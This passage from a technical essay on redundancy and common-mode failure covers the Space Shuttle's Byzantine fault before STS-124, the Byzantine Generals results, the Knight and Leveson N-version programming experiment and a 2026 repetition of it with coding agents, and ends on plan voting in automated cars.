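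Airbus had offered a better check since 2013, in an upgrade that this A330 had not received. The upgraded system can take its starting position directly from the satellites. If a pilot types the position instead, the system rejects it if it doesn't match the satellite position. Either option would have prevented the error at Sydney. Automatic entry, though, starts all three inertial units from the same satellite position, without the second source for comparison that a typed position provides.

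## Computers that wrongly take themselves to hold the same data: the Space Shuttle before STS-124, 2008

On 13 May 2008, the four main computers of the Space Shuttle Discovery disagreed on the launch pad, although all four were healthy. A cracked diode in another unit had weakened the signals that unit sent them, so only some of the computers could read its messages. The software assumed that all four had received the same data, so a computer that reported something different looked faulty, and the others voted it out.

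Unlike the three inertial units on AirAsia X 223, which agreed because they shared a wrong input, Discovery's computers disagreed because they did not share an input that they were designed to share.

### Four identical computers and a different fifth

The Shuttle carried five computers of the same model. During ascent and re-entry, four ran the same primary flight software and the fifth ran a backup program. The crew could not fly the vehicle without a computer, so NASA wanted the Shuttle to keep working fully after one computer failed and to get home safely after a second failed. Garman (1981) explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that this took four computers because a vote needs three, and three had to remain after the first failure.

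IBM built the comparison into the software. According to Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*, each computer added up its critical commands in every cycle and sent the total to the others, which compared it with their own. The actuators that moved the control surfaces provided a second vote. Each actuator combined the forces of four hydraulic channels, one for each computer, so three correct channels could overpower a wrong one while the crew decided what to switch off.

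All this depended on the premise that identical computers with identical inputs and instructions will produce identical outputs, as *Shuttle Architecture and Identical Inputs* (Cox, 2007) states. To keep the computers in step, the software made them wait for one another at set points in the program. They cross-checked their results about 440 times a second, according to *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study* (Johnson). Sensor data travelled over buses, which are shared wires. One computer requested the data on each bus, and all four received the reply.

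As on Ariane 5, identical units gave no protection against an error in their common software. Humphrey and Price's *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System* puts the primary software at more than 400,000 words of memory and estimates that testing every combination of its branches would take over 10,000 years. NASA therefore had another company write a simpler backup for the fifth computer. The backup took no part in the vote. It followed the primary computers' data traffic and took control only if the crew engaged it, after which the crew could not switch back.

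| Fault | Intended protection |
|---|---|
| One computer fails | The others vote it out |
| The primary software contains a dangerous error | The crew engages the backup |
| No computer can read a sensor unit | All four stop using that unit and rely on its duplicates |
| Only one computer cannot read a sensor unit | The others vote that computer out |

The last rule is correct if the computer's own receiver has failed, but Discovery's computers applied it to a fault in the unit sending the data.

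### The backup that delayed the first launch

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's scheduled first flight, the backup computer failed to synchronise with the primary computers. The error was in the primary software, but engineers at first suspected the backup because the primary software had been running for almost 30 hours without apparent trouble.

The problem came from a precaution against computers receiving different data. If four computers read a clock at slightly different instants, one may get 2:59.999 and another 3:00.001, and they may then act in different cycles. To avoid this, the primary software took the current time from the next entry in its queue of scheduled tasks, which was the same in all four computers. The first computer to start up was supposed to find the queue empty and read the real clock instead.

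About two years before the flight, a programming change had unintentionally put an entry in the queue before that first reading. A year later, another change moved the entry slightly further into the future. This created a 1 in 67 chance that the computer would schedule its regular tasks for a time that seemed to have already passed. The operating system would then postpone them by one cycle.

That happened on the launch attempt. Nearly all tasks on all four primary computers ran one cycle late, but a few kept their original timing. The backup computer therefore detected some data requests one cycle earlier than expected. It was designed to ignore any bus with unexpected traffic so that it wouldn't pick up bad data from the primary computers. As a result, it stopped reading data from two of the four groups of critical buses. NASA restarted the computers that night, which cleared the error,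 and launched two days later.

All four primary computers shared the timing error, but the backup detected it because it used its own expected arrival times for the data. Chevers, in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, takes this as a sign that the backup was working as intended.

The error was harmless in itself, and Chevers says the mission could have flown with it. It stopped the launch only because two very different programs had to work together. The primary software ran its most urgent task first, while the backup gave each task a fixed time slot. Late in development, NASA had modified the primary software so that its data requests were regular enough for the backup to follow, but had not converted every task. Garman reports that engineers still argued over whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable, because it also made the system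 more complex.

The 1981 delay is weak evidence against having a backup, because a backup is worth a two-day delay if it can save a crew from a software error that disables four computers. The delay does show that the connection between two different channels needs as much testing as the channels themselves. Separate programming also did not make the two systems fully independent. Chevers describes a test in which the primary and backup results matched closely and were both wrong.

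### How healthy computers come to disagree

Discovery's cracked diode caused a Byzantine fault, one that looks different to different observers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, while traitors among them send different messages to different colleagues. A faulty component can have the same effect by accident. If a sensor goes silent to every computer, or sends them all the same wrong value, the fault is not Byzantine.

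Two receivers can read the same digital signal differently because a bit on the wire is a voltage, which a receiver counts as 1 if it exceeds a threshold. The exact threshold varies between receivers with manufacturing differences, temperature and power supply.

Suppose a sensor unit reports the angle of a control surface as a five-bit binary number. The angle is 22 degrees, or 10110, and the unit normally sends each 1 as 3 volts. A fault lowers the first bit to 2.1 volts.

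| Computer | Threshold | Bits read | Angle | Command (half the angle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 volts | 10110 | 22° | 11° |
| B | 2.2 volts | 00110 | 6° | 3° |
| C | 1.9 volts | 10110 | 22° | 11° |

If A and B compare commands with a tolerance of 1 degree, each classes the other as faulty. Both would pass a self-test, because both calculated correctly from what they received. If C is added, it agrees with A, and the vote removes B. The faulty sensor unit stays in service. If its signal then falls to 1.95 volts, A also reads 6 degrees and no longer agrees with C.

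Real data buses usually check messages for damage, so B might reject the message instead of reading it as 6. A would still have a reading that B lacks.

Lamport and colleagues point out that connecting all the computers to the same wire does not solve the problem, because the marginal signal is on that wire. A signal's timing can also be marginal. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* describes an experiment on TTP/C, a data bus designed for cars with electronic controls, in which researchers bombarded a communication chip with heavy ions. Sometimes the damage made the chip transmit slightly early. Chips with slightly fast clocks accepted the message, those with slower clocks rejected it, and the two groups then stopped communicating with each other. In several runs, the faulty chip kept splitting the remaining group until the whole system failed. Later versions of the chip had extra protection.

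Computers can disagree even when no component has clearly failed. NASA describes how this can happen with median selection when each computer runs its own copy of the selector and samples the sensors at its own times. Suppose each selector drops any reading more than 10 units from the median. Two sensors read 90.5 and 109.5, while the middle one varies between 99 and 101. A selector that samples the middle sensor at 101 drops the low reading, and one that samples it at 99 drops the high reading. From then on, the two selectors use different sets of sensors, and their outputs may diverge.

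### Discovery on the launch pad

Discovery's faulty component was in FA2, a multiplexer/demultiplexer that passed data between the Shuttle's equipment and its computers. Technicians were loading propellant for the STS-124 mission, due to launch on 31 May. The sequence below combines NASA's account with Bergin's *STS-124* (2008), published within days of the event.

| Time | Event | Computers in agreement |
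|---|---|---|
| 12:12 GMT | Computer 4 receives errors from FA2 that the others do not, and they vote it out | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 seconds later | The same happens to computer 2 | 1 and 3 |
| During troubleshooting | Engineers switch off computers 2 and 4 and request a status reading from FA2, after which computer 3 no longer matches computer 1 | None |
| Afterwards | Engineers run computer 1 alone to collect data, then power down the Shuttle | |

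The computers were following their rule for locating faults, which Cox had set out less than nine months earlier. If several computers reported an error when reading a unit, the software attributed the error to the unit or its bus. If only one reported it, the software attributed the error to that computer, which it removed after two consecutive errors. FA2 was sending bad messages 25 times a second, according to Driscoll's *Murphy Was an Optimist*, so two errors could occur within a twentieth of a second.

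The rule failed because the signal weakened gradually. If all four computers had lost FA2's messages together, the rule would have correctly identified FA2 as the source of the fault. Instead, one computer after another lost them, and each newly affected computer was the only one reporting an error. Sklaroff lists a design requirement that a failed computer must not cause a healthy one to identify itself as failed, but this did not cover FA2, which was not a computer.

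Engineers replaced FA2 and started retesting. Bergin reports that they were certain it had caused the problem but did not yet know why it had failed. The later NASA account includes photographs of a crack running right through a diode in the box's data link. A diode normally lets current flow in one direction, but the crack split this one into two conducting pieces with a gap between them, so it behaved like a capacitor, a component that stores charge. In Driscoll's recordings of the signal, the bits grow along the curve of a charging capacitor, so the first bits of a message were too weak for some receivers.

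The photographs and recordings are direct evidence of the crack and the distorted signal. NASA inferred from the order in which the computers dropped out that computer 4 had the least sensitive receiver, followed by computer 2. This inference fits well with the steadily widening crack.

If this had happened during ascent, the Shuttle would have lost two healthy computers from its voting set within seconds. According to Cox, a computer that the others had voted out would have kept commanding its own buses until the crew acted. The actuators could then have received commands based on different data, and Sklaroff warns that such commands will diverge. It is less certain that all four would have separated in flight, because the last split on the pad came only after engineers had switched off two computers and requested a special reading.

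Driscoll thinks engaging the backup probably would not have helped. The fifth computer was the same model and read the same buses, so its receiver might have missed the same bits. But no other computer could have voted it out once it was in control, so it might have worked using data from FA2's duplicates.

NASA had seen a similar split about 25 years earlier, in a laboratory where a technician had fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a bus. The resistors reflected the signal back along the wire and created a standing wave, which was strong at some points and weak at others. Two computers happened to be connected at strong points and two at weak ones, so they split two against two. Replacing the resistors, like replacing FA2, removed the cause of one split but did not change the rule for deciding which unit was at fault.

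### Why three participants are not enough

Before 1980, engineers generally assumed that three computers could tolerate one faulty one. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved that this is wrong when the fault is Byzantine. To tolerate *f* such faults, a system without signed messages needs at least

*n* = 3*f* + 1

participants. That means four for one fault, seven for two and ten for three. The participants include the device that supplies the data as well as the computers that receive it.

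The proof concerns two conditions. All healthy participants must end up with the same value for each source, and if the source is healthy, that value must be the one it sent.

Suppose a source sends a 0 or a 1 to computers A and B, and one of the three is faulty. A and B tell each other what they received. A receives 1 from the source, but B reports that it received 0. There are two possible explanations.

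| Faulty participant | What happened | Value A has to use |
|---|---|---|
| Computer B | The source sent 1 to both, and B passed on the wrong value | 1, because the source is healthy |
| The source | It sent 1 to A and 0 to B | The same value as B |

A receives identical messages in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Any rule that gives the right answer when B is faulty makes A use 1, so A also uses 1 when the source is faulty. The same reasoning applies to B, which receives 0 from the source and a message from A that the source sent 1. B has to use 0 because A might be faulty. When the source is faulty, A therefore uses 1 and B uses 0, although both are healthy.

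More rounds of messages do not help, because the faulty participant can keep its later messages consistent with its earlier ones. Lamport and colleagues warn against trusting informal arguments like this one, since equally plausible ones have turned out to be wrong. However, the 1980 paper contains a rigorous proof that holds even with unlimited rounds. It also extends the result to larger systems. For example, six participants cannot tolerate two faults, because they can be grouped into three pairs, and a faulty pair can mislead the other two pairs just as one faulty participant can mislead two others.

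### How exchanging values restores agreement

Adding a third receiving computer, C, makes four participants. Suppose the source is faulty and sends 1 to A and B but 0 to C. Each receiving computer passes on what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it has.

| Computer | From the source | From the other two computers | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
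| B | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

C discards its own reading and uses 1, so all three healthy computers have the same value. If the source is healthy and C is faulty, the source sends 1 to everyone, but C may pass on 0. A and B each have two reports of 1 and one of 0, so they correctly use 1. If no value has a majority, which can happen when a measurement can take many values, all the healthy computers record a default meaning "no value".

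The procedure does not need to identify the faulty participant, so on Discovery it would have avoided blaming healthy computers. At first, three of the four could read FA2, so all four would have used its data. As more of them lost the signal, there would have been no majority and all four would have recorded no value, so the Shuttle would have lost one data box instead of two computers.

NASA says that the Shuttle's four computers would have been enough to tolerate this fault if the software had handled it correctly. Counting FA2, the system had five participants, one more than the minimum. According to Cox, the computers exchanged reports on whether each reading had succeeded, but used a report from a single computer as grounds for removing that computer. Once engineers had switched off two computers, only FA2 and the other two computers remained, so no exchange of unsigned messages could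 have guaranteed agreement.

The protection requires more messages and adds delay. With one source and three receivers, sending a value takes 3 messages if the receivers don't exchange what they received, and 9 if they do. The basic procedure for tolerating two faults among seven participants takes 156 messages in three rounds.

Signed messages reduce the number of participants needed. A signature is extra data that only the original sender can produce and that any receiver can check. With signatures, a faulty computer can withhold a message but can't alter it unnoticed. With three participants, B could no longer falsely report that a healthy source had sent 0. If a faulty source signed both a 1 and a 0, A and B would detect the conflict and both record no value.

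Pease and colleagues show that signatures let healthy participants agree no matter how many others are faulty. A system that also needs a majority of healthy computers to calculate its output requires 2*f* + 1 computers to tolerate *f* faults, or three for one fault. In a later note on the paper, Lamport complains that engineers reject this option because they think of computationally demanding cryptography. Against random faults, a much simpler code is enough because a broken circuit is very unlikely to produce a valid signature by chance.

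Lamport also wondered whether aircraft builders knew about the problem. A former Boeing engineer told him in 1997 that the company's airliner designers had known since 1986, but that those working on military aircraft and the space station in the late 1980s and early 1990s had not understood it. This is one person's recollection, though the Shuttle's rule for deciding which computer had failed suggests that knowledge of the problem spread unevenly.

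### Agreement on a wrong value

These procedures guarantee that healthy computers use the same data, but not that the data are true. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that if a faulty input device supplies meaningless values, their solution only ensures that every processor uses the same one. In the example with four participants, the computers used 1 because the faulty source had sent it to two of them, but the true value could have been 0.

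Even for a healthy source, the guarantee doesn't cover whether the value is correct, because "healthy" only means that the source follows its instructions and sends everyone the value it holds. An inertial unit that started from the wrong longitude on AirAsia X 223 would have met that definition. If three computers had exchanged its position by this method, they would all have held the same wrong position, near Cape Town.

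A system therefore needs several input devices as well as an exchange between its computers. The computers first agree on what each device sent, then apply the same rule to the agreed list, such as taking the median. The exchange ensures that they all get the same result, but its accuracy depends on how many devices are right. At Perpignan, the exchange would have given every computer the same three angles of attack, about 4.2, 3.8 and 20 degrees, and they would all have calculated a median of 4.2 degrees while the aircraft was stalling.

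## Independently written programs that fail on the same inputs

NASA had a second company write the Shuttle's backup program so that one programming error could not disable all five computers. Multi-version programming, also called N-version programming, applies the same idea to every channel. Several teams each write a complete program from the same specification without consulting each other. The machine runs all the programs on the same inputs and takes a majority vote on their outputs, which works if the teams make different mistakes.

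The benefit depends on how rarely the programs fail on the same inputs. Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who proposed the method with Chen in the late 1970s, called it a "fundamental conjecture" that separate teams would rarely produce coinciding errors. Some supporters relied heavily on this conjecture. Knight and Leveson mention arguments that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and even a suggestion that hobbyists could supply the versions by mail order.

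### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson tested the conjecture by giving one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and telling them not to discuss it. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checked 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether a set of echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combined them into 241 yes-or-no results, including the launch decision.

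The students had 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program had to pass an entry test of 200 random cases. The researchers generated a different 200 for each program, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on the same one million random cases, and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for a case differed from those of a reference program. Each case stood for an unusual event on the radar, and if such events came every ten minutes, a million of them would represent about 20 years of service.

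Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, the average program failed on 702 cases (0.07 percent), and the worst failed on 9,656. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together.

| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

### How many joint failures to expect by chance

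Unrelated programs will sometimes fail on the same case by coincidence. If program *i* fails on *f*ᵢ of the million cases and program *j* on *f*ⱼ, and neither failure makes the other more likely, the expected number of joint failures is *f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ/1,000,000. Adding this up over all 351 pairs gives

expected joint failures ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ / 1,000,000 ≈ 127

The sum counts a case more than once if three or more programs fail on it, but if the programs fail independently, this adds less than one to the total. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reaches the same figure.

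The observed number was ten times the number expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson calculated a *z* value of 100.51, meaning the two numbers were 100.51 standard deviations apart. They needed a value of 2.33 to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

Failures were far more strongly correlated in some pairs of programs than in the average pair. Program 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and program 20, written in Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Program 20 failed on all 323 of the cases where program 8 failed, although the two programmers did not know each other.

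### The same mistake in geometry

One shared fault was in the check for whether three echoes lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if that angle is 0 degrees, with the chosen point at one end, or 180 degrees, with it in the middle. More than one programmer left out the 180-degree case. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases. Two unrelated faults with these failure rates would coincide less than once in a hundred repetitions of the million-case test.

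Programs can also share a fault but rarely fail on the same input. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the specification required. This error caused 71 to 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of the four fail on the same case only eight times.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem are harder, or that compilers and ordinary tests remove individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. They doubt the specification was to blame, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

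### The objections and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, rejected the experiment as a test of their method. They argued that students had written the programs casually, for a small problem and with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published. Programming experience did not seem to help much. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience introduced faults that coincided with those of a Virginia student who had none.

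The critics also reported that their own six-program experiment gave a different result, with only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. But a count of identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because Knight and Leveson had found that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. The UCLA team had not tested statistically whether its programs failed independently, so its result could not contradict theirs. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

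Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of programs produce the same wrong output, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every case in which a majority failed. They replied that a system with no majority has also failed, because it was supposed to keep working. That is right for a fail-operational system, but Joseph's distinction matters in a fail-safe one, because programs that are wrong in different ways at least set off the comparator. The distinction made no difference to these data, though, since the outcome was the same when the researchers voted on each of the 241 results separately.

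NASA then ran a larger experiment, which Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) describe in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Sixty programmers at four universities produced 20 versions of an aerospace program. According to Knight and Leveson, the researchers also found that the versions did not fail independently.

The size of the effect may still be unusual. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that the interceptor problem contains many "or" operations, which hide errors. Suppose a condition is true if any group of echoes meets it, and two programs each misjudge a different group. Both errors stay hidden when another group meets the condition. They become visible in the same cases, when no other group does, so the programs appear to fail together even if their internal mistakes are unrelated. Bishop's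 analysis suggests that this masking alone could multiply joint failures by ten or a hundred, and he says the problem may be "something of a 'worst case'".

A later flight-control experiment gives the critics some support. It used a stricter version of the UCLA process, and 11 of its 12 programs had no known faults after two rounds of acceptance testing. Careful development reduces shared faults, but only by reducing faults in general, and a program without faults doesn't need a vote. Knight and Leveson also claimed less than their critics supposed. They said that their result applied to one problem, and that multi-version programming might still work but would be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts.

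### Why separate work does not produce independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain the result without assuming that programmers influence each other. They consider all the programs that teams might write from a specification and define θ(*x*) as the fraction that fail on input *x*. A difficult input has a high θ. They model hiring a team as drawing one program at random from this population.

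On a given input, one program fails with probability θ(*x*). Two programs drawn separately both fail with probability θ(*x*)², because neither draw affects the other. The next step is to average over all the inputs that the machine meets in service. If E stands for that average,

P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both programs fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The second equation uses the definition of the variance, Var(θ), which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Independent failures would give E[θ]² alone. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so in this model separately written programs almost always fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, on which the other program is also more likely to fail.

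In the example below, a single program always fails on 1 input in 1,000, but the difficulty is spread differently.

| Where the difficulty lies | One program fails | Both of two fail | A vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, θ = 0.001 | 1,000 per million | 1 per million | 3 per million |
| 1 input in 100, θ = 0.1 | 1,000 per million | 100 per million | 280 per million |
| 1 input in 600, θ = 0.6 | 1,000 per million | 600 per million | 1,080 per million |

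For the middle row, E[θ] is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and E[θ²] is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. So when one program fails, the other also fails with probability one in ten, which matches the proportion of shared failures in the earlier beta-factor example. The vote fails when at least two of the three programs fail, which has probability 3θ² − 2θ³ on each input. This exceeds θ whenever θ is above one half. In the bottom row, most teams get the hard inputs wrong, so the vote is slightly worse than a single program.

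The 1986 data fall between these extremes. No more than 8 of the 27 programs failed on any one case, so θ never rose much above 0.3 and voting helped considerably. The published counts imply that an average set of three programs would fail on about 37 cases in a million, one-nineteenth as many as an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the set would have failed on about one case in a million.

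### Forcing the programs to differ

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every program from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider what happens if the teams have to use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The probability that both programs fail becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

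The covariance, Cov, measures whether inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. For example, suppose programs written with method A fail only on a group of inputs that makes up 1 percent of the total, each with probability 0.1, and programs written with method B fail at the same rate only on a different 1 percent. Each program fails on 1 input in 1,000, but a program from A and a program from B never fail together. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on 1 input in a million.

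Bishop describes tests of reactor-protection programs by teams in England, Norway and Finland, in which the researchers could switch individual faults on and off. Some pairs of faults coincided much less often than chance would predict. The faulty function in one program erred only by giving a 1, and the corresponding function in the other erred only by giving a 0, so the two were never wrong on the same input.

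That was luck, however, and most of the strongly linked pairs in the same tests failed together because of problems in the common specification. A designer could plan for a negative covariance only by knowing in advance which inputs each method handles badly, and could then correct the programs directly. A more realistic aim is to choose methods that depend on different knowledge. Using a different programming language seems to do little by itself. Bishop found hardly any connection between the choice of language and the number of shared faults.

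### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Writing several versions of a program was expensive, so for a long time only a few safety-critical systems used the method. Language models have made extra versions cheap. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it write, run and correct code. The researchers used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the 200-case entry test, and the researchers then ran those on a million random cases.

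Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, 3.7 times the expected 115.36 (*z* = 29.20). This ratio is lower than the tenfold excess of 1986, but one very poor program distorts it. The paper does not list every program's failures, but the following breakdown reproduces its totals.

| Number of programs | Failures each | Inputs on which they failed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 10 | the same 10 |
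| 16 | 419 | the same 419 |
| 1 | 435 | no input that defeated another program |
| 1 | 969 | the same 419, and 550 others |
| 1 | 10,469 | the same 419, and 10,050 others |

Pairs that include the worst program account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Without that program, the expected number would be about 31, and the observed number would still be 429.

The failures on the 419 inputs come from one mistake about circles. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program needs the smallest circle that encloses them. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The circumcircle is larger if the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees; otherwise the two circles are the same. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but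 their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the faulty program reports that the points do not fit.

Using different vendors or languages did not prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues found 87 pairs of programs from different agent systems that failed on exactly the same inputs, and 81 such pairs written in different languages. Only the programs from OpenAI's Codex had no failures, and nobody could have counted on that beforehand.

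The paper attributes most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits some smaller faults, where programs by one Gemini model measured an angle from the other side and got a different answer in borderline cases. It is less convincing for the circle error, because whether three points fit inside a circle is a clear question with one right answer. The agents' programs used a familiar formula that solves a slightly different problem, much as the students' programs used cosines in place of angles.

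Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved completely from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

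### How much the vote gained

Ron and colleagues nevertheless regard their result as strong evidence for voting. They formed all 17,296 sets of three programs and applied a majority vote to each. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a set of three, and 68 percent of the sets had no failures, compared with 56 percent of the single programs.

Much of that improvement comes from outvoting the worst program. Its 10,469 failures account for 218 of the average of 387 failures per program across the 48 programs. Without it, single programs average about 173 failures and sets of three about 123, so voting removes 29 percent of the failures instead of 66 percent.

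Protection against one bad program is still worthwhile, since nobody knew which one was bad when it passed the entry test. A program that fails on about 1 percent of cases has roughly a one in eight chance of passing a 200-case test. But a longer test would have caught it more cheaply than two extra programs. Its chance of passing 1,000 cases would have been about 1 in 37,000. A program with the circle error would still have passed the 1,000-case test about two times in three.

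Voting gave little protection against the circle error. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, so a program chosen at random had a 37.5 percent chance of failing on them. A set of three fails on these inputs if it includes at least two of the 18. Of the 17,296 possible sets, 5,406 do, so voting reduces the chance of failure only to 31 percent. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these inputs have a θ of 0.375, which is close to 0.5, the level above which voting makes failure more likely.

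The students' programs gained much more from voting because they shared their faults less widely. Voting among three programs cut the average failure rate by a factor of 19 for the students' programs and three for the agents'. On average, a single agent's program failed less often than a single student's, but a vote among three agents' programs failed more often, on 131 cases in a million compared with 37 for the students'. The two experiments generated their random cases differently, so the absolute figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that more reliable programs do not necessarily make a more reliable vote.

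A fail-safe arrangement would have done better. In 154 (14 percent) of the 1,128 possible pairs of agents' programs, both programs fail on the same inputs. In the other pairs, a comparator would have caught every failure, provided the machine could safely stop.

Disagreements between the programs may be most useful before the programs go into service. Thirty of the 48 programs handled those 419 inputs correctly, so comparing even a few versions would probably have exposed the circle error. An engineer could then have found the right answer and corrected the code. Bishop reports that this kind of comparison found 31 of 33 distinct faults in the reactor-protection programs, in a test where researchers investigated every disagreement. Researchers found fewer faults in two other experiments, perhaps partly because they counted a fault as found only if a majority vote identified the wrong program.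 Voting can also hide a disagreement that someone should investigate, because it lets the machine keep running.

### What reliability anyone can claim

The independence assumption is attractive because it turns modest test results into very high reliability figures. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example in which three programs run once a second and each fails on one run in a million. If their failures are independent, a voting system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the same test results are compatible with any failure rate for the voting system from zero to about one in every 100 hours.

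Testing the voted system directly avoids assuming that the programs fail independently, but it takes far too long. For Butler and Finelli's target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, a single test system would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested in parallel would need 114 years. Tests of feasible length can also mislead. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

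Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can therefore disprove independence for programs that fail fairly often, but no experiment can confirm it at the reliability that aircraft need. The same limitation applies to the 11,844 sets of agents' programs that had no failures. A million cases without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million cases. If the cases represent unusual events ten minutes apart, as in the 1986 estimate, the upper bound is about 2 failures in 100,000 hours, some 18,000 times the rate of one in a billion per hour that aviation rules allow. The large number of sets without failures adds little evidence, because they all use the same 48 programs and the same million cases.

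Regulators nevertheless need a reliability figure. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that redundancy lets them calculate one that would take impossibly long to establish in laboratory tests, as long as they treat the redundant parts as independent. Measuring how independent the parts are would take equally long tests. The calculation also leaves out causes of failure that nobody has thought of. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747. Until then, the industry had considered all four engines failing so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

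Downer accepts that airliners generally turn out to be as safe as regulators predict, but he credits this mostly to experience. Regulators have long records of earlier aircraft and require new designs to resemble them closely, so they depend less on the calculations than it appears. This persuasively explains why doubtful arithmetic has done so little harm in aviation. It is much less reassuring in fields where designs change quickly and no such record exists, because regulators there have to rely on the calculations themselves. For programs written by coding agents, the defensible claim is a failure rate measured for the whole voting system, on inputs like those it will meet in service.

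## Automated cars: choosing between driving plans when channels may misread the same scene

The programs in the interceptor experiments gave yes-or-no answers, which made their votes easy to count. An automated car has to choose a path and a speed, and two channels that both work correctly may choose differently, with one braking for an obstacle and the other steering around it. Developers therefore combine channels in other ways, such as having one channel check another's plan, comparing the objects that each has detected, or voting only on whether to brake. These methods can deal with one faulty channel, but none helps if every channel misreads the scene in the same way.

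### Why safe plans are hard to vote on

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h and a crate lies 25 metres ahead, with room to pass on either side. Three channels each propose a safe plan. The table ignores reaction time.

| Plan | Braking | Sideways movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 7 m/s² | none | stops after 20 m |
| Channel 2 | none | 2 m left | passes the crate |
| Channel 3 | none | 2 m right | passes the crate |
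| Average of the three | 2.3 m/s² | none | hits the crate at 46 km/h |
| Median of each column | none | none | hits the crate at 60 km/h |

The median works well for airspeed because all the readings are estimates of one true value, but a driving problem can have several good answers with bad ones in between.

A voter can avoid mixing plans by looking for two that nearly match and passing one of them on. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* for triple modular redundancy, in which three channels each carry out the whole driving task. If no two plans are similar enough, the voter passes on nothing, and the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre stored in advance, such as a controlled stop. In the crate example, the car would make that stop even though all three channels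 had found a safe plan.

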